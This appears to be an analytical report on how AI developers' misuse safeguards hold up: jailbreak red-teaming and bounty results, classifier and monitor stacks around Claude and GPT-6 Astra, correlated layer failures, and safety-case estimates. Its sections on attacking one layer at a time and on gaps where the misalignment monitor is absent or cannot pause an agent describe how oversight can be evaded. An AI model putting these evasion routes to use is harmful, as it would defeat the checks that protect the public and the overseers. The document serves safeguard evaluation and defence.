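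So a universal jailbreak was possible, and for a few people it took one or two working weeks. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants had a grader to check their answers. The successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question alone. But participants were also new to this type of defence, and Anthropic expects attackers to develop techniques for it.

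The released product used yet another set of classifiers. They were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests, so it warned that they might be less robust than the ones the red-teamers had attacked. To compare the two systems, it ran both on a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%.

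This comparison makes it less likely that the new classifiers were much weaker. But people had devised those attacks against an early version of the system, and nobody had had a chance to adapt to the new one. OpenAI's later refusal score for Astra has the same weakness, because it comes from prompts written to defeat its earlier models.

In another automated test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7%. This figure is less precise than the number of examples suggests, because Sharma and colleagues had found that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others, and the test doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle questions outside the 25. The classifiers blocked less on broader tests. They blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for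 dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% in a test of practical virology. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything in these two tests, because both leave out the most dangerous material. The classifiers did block everything in a set drawn from Anthropic's own trial on planning an attack.

Anthropic could have made the classifiers stricter, but classifiers add a computing load to every conversation, which Anthropic calls "moderate", and they sometimes block legitimate scientists. The design that red-teamers tested most heavily was therefore impractical to run for all customers.

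### Does slowing attackers stop them?

A delay of 50 hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but it adds only a week or two for someone planning to spend months on a weapon. The delay prevents an attack only if the attacker lacks the skill to find a jailbreak at all, or if Anthropic fixes the weakness before the attacker has learned enough. Novices in biology may well lack that skill, but they don't need it if someone who has it publishes or sells a working jailbreak.

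The bounty programme is meant to get such experts to bring their jailbreaks to Anthropic first. In May 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. The top payment comes to $520 an hour for a 50-hour job. The programme works only if nobody else will pay more for a jailbreak, and Anthropic committed to watching for signs of a black market that paid better.

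It also tested how well repairs work. Staff split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half. They had a language model write many variations on the attacks in the older half, then retrained the classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

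Splitting the prompts by date was a good design because it imitates a defender who has seen only past attacks. But the newer attacks came from the same exercise as the older ones and probably had a lot in common with them. Anthropic concedes that some future methods will get round this kind of repair entirely and require new defences, which could take weeks or months to build.

From all this Anthropic derived its only quantitative forecast. It expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and that even then they would make the model's answers somewhat worse. Over three months, that would give an attacker nine to 18 days of access at most, which is plenty of time for a few dozen questions. The attacker would have to save up questions and wait, and a failed experiment might delay them by a week, but these delays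 would be a nuisance rather than a barrier. The forecast is reassuring mainly if the attacker needs help almost every day, or if the jailbroken answers are bad enough to mislead.

Anthropic went on to consider six other ways of getting sustained help:

- finding a universal jailbreak and keeping it secret
- buying one that others have kept secret
- abusing a vetted customer's exemption
- stealing the model's weights for private use
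- using a stolen copy that somebody else has made widely available
- asking questions that look harmless but serve the project

It judged each of them unlikely, but gave no probability for any of them or for at least one succeeding. It considered secret jailbreaks unlikely because an attacker would have to be well ahead of all the bounty hunters and hobbyists looking for the same thing. This reasoning is plausible for a lone novice but less so for a skilled group that keeps quiet, since Anthropic cannot fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and its best chance of noticing one in use was the slower monitoring after the fact.

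### From answers to a weapon

Anthropic argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, which matters because an attacker needs results that work. In the public challenge, graders gave a point for each relevant detail. Averaged over the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored about 70% of what a model without safeguards scored. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the figure doesn't show the highest score they could have reached. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than those from the model without safeguards, 4.8 against 4.4.

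A small trial provided a better test. It involved 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. Each had up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the last had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, while the group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search.

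This is the most relevant experiment in the report, because it measured what a novice could do with a broken safeguard. The trial was very small, with eight people per group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). It could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that others would degrade the model as much. People using a jailbreak that did not degrade the model would presumably have done as well as the group whose model had no safeguards.

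Even someone with a good plan has to carry it out, and many experts think that growing a virus takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and struggle to put into words. The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on this barrier gives a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded in complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. A single case about explosives doesn't settle the question for viruses, which also have to be kept alive, but it makes a lack of training harder to treat as a safeguard.

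In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that it struggles to estimate from test scores how much Claude would help a real attacker over several months. It is unsure who the attackers are and how skilled they would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it can test only on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Question-based tests can also give a misleading picture of the safeguards. A real project consists mostly of ordinary laboratory problems, such as a contaminated culture or a degraded reagent, and a classifier that blocks the few most incriminating questions might still answer many about these problems. Anthropic says it designed its classifiers to block harmful help sought through innocent-looking requests, but the public version of its 2025 report describes no experiment in which testers tried to get help that way.

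### What counted as enough

The policy in force in May 2025 required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and it listed seven criteria, from threat modelling to rules for trusted users. Anthropic decided that it could not set a numerical target for the robustness requirement, because there are no solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons to calculate one from. It instead interpreted the requirement qualitatively, as identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in them.

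Anthropic also set out two stricter readings of its policy that a critic might prefer. One would require protection against every path, however improbable, and the other would require safeguards that never fail. Anthropic rejected both, pointing out that the policy's provisions on monitoring and rapid repair would make no sense if the defences had to be perfect. It added that the burden of very restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits and that such measures would conflict with its aim of proportionate risk governance.

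Anthropic was right not to require perfect safeguards, but perfection and "significant obstacles" weren't the only possible standards. The policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. That criterion concerns the chance of success, whereas "significant obstacles" concerns the effort required. Fifty hours of skilled work is certainly an obstacle, but whether success is highly unlikely also depends on how many skilled people try and what they do with the result. Anthropic didn't estimate either.

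The company had a more modest goal when it wrote the standard. It wanted to end a situation in which universal jailbreaks were freely available and easy for almost anyone to use, and the red-teaming results are good evidence that it did.

The policy also required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. The forecast of one day in five to ten comes closest to meeting this requirement. It also gave Anthropic something definite to check a year later.

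### The same argument in 2026

Anthropic now includes its safeguards reports in its regular Risk Reports, and the February 2026 edition repeats most of the argument from May 2025. Anthropic still assumes the attacker is a novice who needs help for weeks or months, and still considers a public universal jailbreak the main danger. The evidence changed because Anthropic could now draw on most of a year of operation.

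Anthropic had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, so the forecast had held comfortably. More than 100 people a month were taking part in the bounty programme, which now paid up to $45,000. They and other red-teamers had found jailbreaks in private, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest. It had also repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper to run, and had tested significant new versions in a dedicated bounty before using them.

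Other parts of the argument had become weaker. Repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped, though it did not publish the times. It had also lowered the priority of the slower monitoring of past conversations, the measure most likely to reveal a secret jailbreak in use, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. The outside firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums either, but Anthropic noted that they might have failed to get into the right forums. Its evidence about public jailbreaks was therefore much better than its evidence about secret ones.

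Unlike the 2025 report, the February report gave an overall level of risk. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophes involving known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating covered both the risk its models added to that already posed by other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and safeguards. The report gave no number and did not define the levels. In a comment on the August edition, thezvi observed that nothing strictly separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an external review of another part of the February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating there.

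Six months later, Anthropic revised the biological rating to "low", and applied the change to February as well, because its contractors' filters had lapsed for eleven months. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so staff could find problems later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the firms that supplied the contractors.

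In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it would consider any period with the output classifiers down somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected the classifiers to be down only rarely. By that measure, the forecast failed badly for the contractors, though it held for the public. The bounty hunters could not have discovered this because they were attacking classifiers that were switched on.

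After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but it lowered its confidence anyway, because the discovery suggested that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This seems the right response, because the rating had depended on the assumption that the safeguards were running wherever people used the models, and Anthropic had just learned that it wasn't good at checking this.

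The argument is different for novel weapons, which are designed to be worse than anything yet seen. In February, Anthropic rated the risk as "low", with substantial uncertainty, because it believed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help a well-resourced team. It had not extended the classifiers to all the relevant uses, and doubted that this would benefit society overall, because it might hinder medical research. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic accepted that its models might significantly help the people it was worried about. It still found them below the threshold, which it had rewritten to require that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The models' limited ability is still a reason for the low rating, but a weaker one than in February.

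None of these reports had much information about who was actually trying to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, covers accounts that the company had shut down over the previous eight months. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* recounts that these included five cases of biological research that could have helped with weapons. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist intending harm and accepted that the work might have been legitimate research on vaccines or cures, but closed the accounts as a precaution. The cases confirm that staff act on suspicious use, though the scientists who lost access may have done nothing wrong. They offer almost no help in estimating the number of real attackers, since a careful attacker would look much like a legitimate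 researcher.

The chapter on misaligned AI in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a more explicit argument. It sets out eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations, so a critic can say which step they reject. One critic, thezvi, did this, accepting some claims and disputing others one by one. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons has less of this structure.

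## How can several imperfect layers support one claim?

Anthropic's 2025 argument depended mainly on one kind of protection, its real-time classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on several layers and judged them as a whole. Good scores for the separate layers don't establish how well they work together, because two layers that each stop 90% of attacks may stop 99% together, or only 90% if they miss the same attacks.

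### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned for severe cyber harm caused either by a malicious user or by the model acting without authorisation. The table lists the layers that act during or after a conversation, as OpenAI describes them in Astra's system card.

| Layer | What it checks | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation, as Astra itself processes it | While Astra writes its answer | Refuse or give a safe answer |
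| Activation classifiers | Patterns in Astra's internal activity | While Astra writes, in higher-risk uses | Pause the answer for a separate check |
| Topical classifier | Whether messages concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity | In every conversation, in real time | Pass the content to the reasoning monitor |
| Reasoning monitor | Flagged content, compared with a list of threat types | In real time, after a flag | Block the response |
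| Misalignment monitor | Astra's reasoning and actions, with the user's instructions | Alongside the agent's work | Pause or end the conversation |
| Account enforcement | A user's behaviour over time | After an account reaches a risk threshold | Restrict, suspend or ban the account |

The activation classifiers look for internal patterns that suggest Astra is about to produce harmful content. If they find one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each model because the patterns differ. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also switches Astra to a stricter refusal setting and gives the monitors more context.

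A malicious user faces fewer separate barriers than the table suggests. The reasoning monitor checks only what the topical classifier has flagged, so a harmful exchange gets through if either of them misses it. If the classifier missed 2% of harmful exchanges and the monitor missed 5% of those it received, together they would miss 2% + 98% × 5% = 6.9%, more than the monitor would miss if it checked everything.

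Developers accept this loss because running the more careful model on every message is expensive. OpenAI limits it by using two kinds of topical classifier and passing on anything that either one flags. Anthropic's researchers use a similar design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They set a first stage that needs little computing to flag the vast majority of known attacks, since a false alarm there only uses more computing time.

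OpenAI also sends conversations flagged by the activation classifiers to the reasoning monitor, so an attack that the monitor misclassifies would probably get past both. Account enforcement depends on the monitors too, because they identify risky accounts. A user whose jailbreak goes unnoticed may never be reviewed, though OpenAI's investigators look for misuse after the fact. During the conversation, protection against a malicious user depends on roughly two checks, Astra's refusal and the reasoning monitor's classification.

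The misalignment monitor covers the other route. It works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers and later enforcement measures "to decorrelate our safeguards". It wants the layers to make different mistakes. The system card does not describe the same approach for cybersecurity, the area in which Astra reached Critical, and it gives no measurement of how often the layers fail together in either area.

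### What multiplication promises

Safety engineers often picture protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this model to AI and examines whether different safety methods are likely to share the same weaknesses.

The arithmetic behind the picture is simple. If layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that miss 10%, 10% and 5% of attacks would together miss

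0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

which is one attack in 2,000. Now suppose that 2% of attacks have some feature that defeats all three layers at once. The total is then about 2%, forty times higher. The separate scores can be identical in both cases, because the shared 2% can be part of the 10%, the 10% and the 5%. A developer who tests the layers one at a time therefore cannot tell whether one attack in 2,000 gets through or one in 50.

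The shared weakness also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the third layer's miss rate to 2.5% would halve the total miss rate if the layers were independent, but the total barely changes while the shared 2% remains. Engineers who study common-cause failure use the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes as the probability that a common cause makes the other components fail too. For the third layer in the example, it is 40%, because the shared weakness accounts for two of the five percentage points in that layer's original miss rate.

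These figures are for a single try. At 0.05% per try, an attacker who can make 1,000 tries without being banned has a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). If each try also carries a 5% chance of a ban, an account lasts about 20 tries on average, and its chance of succeeding before the ban is only about 1%. But an attacker with 50 such accounts gets about 1,000 tries in total, and the chance of at least one success is again about 39%. How much bans help therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

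Bans help much less with the shared weakness. If each try has a 2% chance of success, a single account has about a 29% chance of succeeding before the ban, and using two accounts raises the overall chance to about 50%.

OpenAI counts attempts in a similar way in one of its tests of Astra. Automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and when they are allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its surrounding safeguards, so the result covers only one layer.

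The arithmetic treats each attempt as independent, but real attackers learn from failure. It also treats one success as enough, which may be true for a cyberattack but not for a biological weapon if the attacker needs sustained help.

### Do real layers fail together?

Separate training is a sensible way to get different mistakes, but an old software engineering experiment gives reason for caution. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently to the same specification would fail independently, so that one could cover for another. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents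 and also found substantial common failure.

Astra's refusals and monitors are similarly connected, because OpenAI derives both from its own safety policies and threat analysis. If that analysis leaves out a route to harm, training the two layers separately will not make either one cover it.

Yang measured the effect directly for gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One gate was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were four language models acting as judges.

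Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Pairing a judge with the text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. The two judges gave as much protection as about 1.3 layers, and the mixed pair as much as about two. Yang also tested adding rules for cloud services to the text patterns, which cut the patterns' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under a stricter way of counting misses. The new rules caught nothing that any three judges together had let through. A developer scoring each layer separately would have recorded an improvement, but the whole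 stack was no safer on that test.

No attacker adapted to the gates in Yang's study, so the favourable result for mixed pairs may not hold against someone who knows the rules. Even without an attacker, the text patterns missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar set of cases.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar advantage for mixed layers. They compared a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity much as OpenAI's activation classifiers do, with separate language models trained to classify conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's judgments correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' judgments did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. However, the attacks were a fixed collection, and nobody had adapted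 them to the probe.

Safeguards that work well in ordinary use can fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards around two older, openly available language models, adapting the attack to each one. On one of the models, a probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well in ordinary use, but it blocked none of the requests that the attack had optimised. Nearly all the protection came from a separate guard model, which cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference.

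Alotaibi and Ahmed also give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input. If the layers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of attacks, and their failures have correlation *ρ* (0 for independent failures, 1 for identical ones), the share that gets past both is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ* √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If two layers each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.4 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%. The second layer still stops more than half of what the first lets through, so it is useful, but far less so than if their misses were independent.

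Part of the correlation arises because some harmful requests are easier to get past any safeguard, however the layers are designed. In the experiment, this alone accounted for about 71% of the association between the weaker safeguards. Using a more unusual detector would not remove this part of the correlation. A developer would have to find the easier requests and strengthen several layers against them.

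Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a stack's performance from tests of single safeguards, and their estimates were also too optimistic. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, attacks on the assembled stack succeeded more often than estimated. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, against an estimated 60%. The models were small and old by current standards, so the percentages don't transfer to Astra, but the experiment is a good reason to test the whole stack together.

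### Turning red-team results into a risk estimate

Multiplying miss rates is not the only way to combine layers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure how much time the safeguards cost an attacker and then estimate how many attackers would give up. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their invented developer wants to show that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from novices above a stated level. It proceeds as follows:

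1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to these requests from the protected assistant. The developer records how many requests each person has got through after each amount of time.
3. The system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and the developer adds time to their record for each ban. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.
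4. The developer combines the records into a curve showing the time needed to get any given number of requests past the safeguards.
5. An "uplift model" uses this curve, with estimates of how many people try and how long they persist, to calculate the harm that the assistant adds.

The calculation in the last step is

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards change only *p*(*t*), delaying the point at which an attacker reaches any given chance of success by the amount of time the red-teamers needed.

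As a hypothetical example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and an unprotected assistant gives each a 10% chance of success after 30 days and 300 answered requests. If half of them would persist for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. Now suppose safeguards add 60 days, and only one person in ten would persist for 90. The expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If 0.05 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the assistant's uplift, meaning the successes it adds, falls from 0.45 to 0.05 a year.

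The estimate of persistence matters as much as the red-teaming. With the same red-team results, if three people in ten would persist for 90 days, the uplift would be 0.25, five times higher.

An advantage of this method over multiplying the layers' failure rates is that the developer does not have to assume the layers fail independently. Red-teamers face the refusals and classifiers together, so an attack that defeats both appears in the results as a short jailbreak time. The method also handles bans carefully, adding no time for a new account when a jailbreak would go unnoticed. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that bans are tested separately because testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

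Clymer and colleagues also plan for the safeguards to fail after release. They simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to make progress, so a developer that keeps its promise to correct the problem within one month would be in time. Keeping that promise depends on noticing the problem. Their safety case also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout. The support for this claim is the developer's commitments and the lack of outsiders likely to remove the safeguards, but Anthropic's lapse with its contractors had an internal cause.

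Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. For example, the model assumes that nobody can cause large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work. That may be reasonable for a novice working with a pathogen, but not for a model like Astra, which built a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The researchers say their approach is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

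The method builds on a more general procedure, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which has five steps. The institute asks a developer to state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then list the safeguards it plans to use, covering those that stop harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that keep the others working over time. The developer then gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders produce or review some of the evidence. The steps include no formula for combining layers and no pass mark, so a developer could follow them all and still make the final decision by judgment.

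The table shows what information the two methods need and why it is hard to get.

| Information needed | Used by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement, attacker and set of assumptions | Both | Developers often keep the details of threats confidential |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Clymer and colleagues; one possible kind of evidence for the institute | Red-teamers rarely have months to spend, as a real attacker might |
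| Time needed to replace a banned account | Clymer and colleagues | Red-teamers cannot use illegal methods, so experts have to guess |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Clymer and colleagues | Developers can run only harmless substitutes for a real attack |
| Number and persistence of attackers | Clymer and colleagues | There are very few known cases to count |
| Whether safeguards still work after release | Both | Developers may not notice a gap or a secret jailbreak |

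The exercise is still useful when an entry is missing. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and a written estimate of persistence at least gives critics a number to dispute.

### Attackers who work on one layer at a time

Researchers have shown that attackers can defeat a layered pipeline by working on one layer at a time, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note in their review of earlier work. This weakens any argument based only on the number of layers.

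Developers can hide which layer blocked a request. An attacker who learns only that the request failed has to work against all the layers at once, which is closer to the situation in which the layers' failure rates can be multiplied. When OpenAI hired four private organisations to attack Astra's safeguards, it gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, which ordinary users don't get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, and this is stronger evidence for the safeguards because the testers had that advantage.

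But concealment protects less if someone leaks the design or works it out, and it makes it harder for legitimate users to learn why the system stopped them. Clymer and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have. A developer that does this, and tests with the feedback switched on, does not need to rely on secrecy in its safety case.

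Diversity between layers is a more durable answer, provided the developer measures it. The best evidence so far favours combining layers that work in different ways, such as text-pattern matching with a language model, or a probe with a separate classifier. Checks on users may add more than another check on text, because a phrasing that fools two classifiers does not help a banned user pass an identity check. OpenAI's account enforcement adds some diversity, but it would add more if it relied less on the same monitors that attackers are trying to fool.

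### Has any developer published a combined figure?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how often an attacker would get past all its safeguards, or how much effort that would take, and no other developer appears to have done so. OpenAI reports scores for Astra's refusals and a separate "end-to-end" score for the topical classifier and reasoning monitor together. Outsiders cannot multiply these scores to get even a rough combined estimate, because OpenAI used different test sets. The jailbreak tests of refusals use prompts written by automated attackers, while the monitor's test uses borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and artificial examples. Calculating a combined figure would require results for both layers on the same attacks.

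In tests reported by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its newest real-time classifiers. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation of classifiers. But because this rate is based on a single discovery, the true rate could be more than five times higher, which would make the new system no better than the old one.

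The figure is useful because it covers the model and its classifiers together, but it leaves out the effect of account bans and of repairs after release. It also depends on who was attacking. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, although no participant in the programme had found one.

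The lack of a combined figure is partly a research problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all these parts.

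GovAI would judge those levels against different kinds of attacker, which is better than aiming for a single percentage. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one guard model let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, even though the second attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

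## Does the answer depend on who has access and by which route?

The protections around Astra vary by user and interface. OpenAI can make the model refuse more requests from accounts it distrusts and fewer from security firms it has vetted, and one of its monitors runs on only some interfaces. Whether protections are sufficient therefore depends on the setting. The same model may be acceptable when only a few vetted engineers have access, doubtful on a public website, and unprotected once anyone can download its weights.

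In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. The case for release therefore depends on the safeguards working for Fable and on the partners being trustworthy for Mythos.

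The table lists the main routes to a model. The rows on apps, interfaces and record-keeping describe OpenAI's arrangements, and the row on cloud platforms describes Anthropic's.

| Route | Safeguards that remain | What is weaker or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Refusals, misuse monitors, misalignment monitor, account bans | Banned users may open new accounts |
| Programming interface (API) | The same | OpenAI may not know who the end user is |
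| API, Chat Completions | Refusals, misuse monitors, bans | No misalignment monitor |
| API, stateless requests | Refusals, misuse monitors, bans, misalignment alerts | The monitor cannot link requests or pause the agent |
| Zero data retention | Refusals, real-time checks, bans | Staff have no stored conversations to search |
| Cloud platforms | The developer's classifiers and usage rules | Another company stands between developer and customer |
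| Vetted organisations | Identity checks, monitoring, some refusals | Most refusals of the approved kind of work |
| Internal use | Isolation, access controls, misalignment monitoring | The model works close to the company's own systems |
| Published weights | Refusal training, until someone removes it | Everything else |

### Apps and programming interfaces

ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have the full set of layers of safeguards. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task, the user may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue, with the monitor still running. Letting the user decide makes sense when the agent has done something the user didn't want, but it doesn't protect against a user who did want it. Misuse monitors and account bans are meant to address that case.

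Businesses usually reach the model through the API, which lets their own software send it requests. A flagged task there stops, and nobody can resume it. OpenAI also knows less about who is asking, because one business customer may serve thousands of people. It therefore lets customers attach an identifier to each end user. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it can then suspend one suspicious person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers it may cut off the whole organisation, which gives customers a good reason to provide them. But an attacker who signs up with a dozen small services built on Astra would still look like a dozen different people.

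OpenAI admits to two gaps in the misalignment monitor. One is that it doesn't run on the Chat Completions interface, because a model there cannot reason and use tools at the same time. This is a fair reason in general, since the monitor reads the model's reasoning and a model that cannot think between actions is worse at planning a long operation. But it is weaker for Astra than for earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take people under four minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

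The monitor also works poorly on stateless requests, which carry no lasting link to earlier requests. It still checks each one and can alert the customer's security team, but it cannot combine the requests into a record of everything the agent did, and it cannot pause the agent. If an agent collects passwords in one request and sends them elsewhere in another, each step might look ordinary, and only the customer could act on any alert. Neither gap helps someone who simply asks for an attack, because the misuse monitors scan every conversation.

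### Customers who want no records

Some businesses do not want an AI company to keep the health data or financial records they handle. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it does not store their prompts or answers after processing them. It also leaves this content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Real-time checks still apply, and OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers.

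OpenAI loses the ability to connect conversations. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from a defender, but together they may suggest an attack.

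Anthropic responded by requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for at least 30 days. It told Axios it expected the decision to be "unpopular with customers" and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, while the content stays on the customer's computers or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a signal giving the type and severity of any problem detected, but its staff cannot read the conversation.

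This restores much of the lost detection but makes mistakes harder to correct. An innocent customer can clear up a false alarm by sharing the conversation, but a malicious one will not share it, so OpenAI has to decide whether to ban the customer without anyone having read the evidence.

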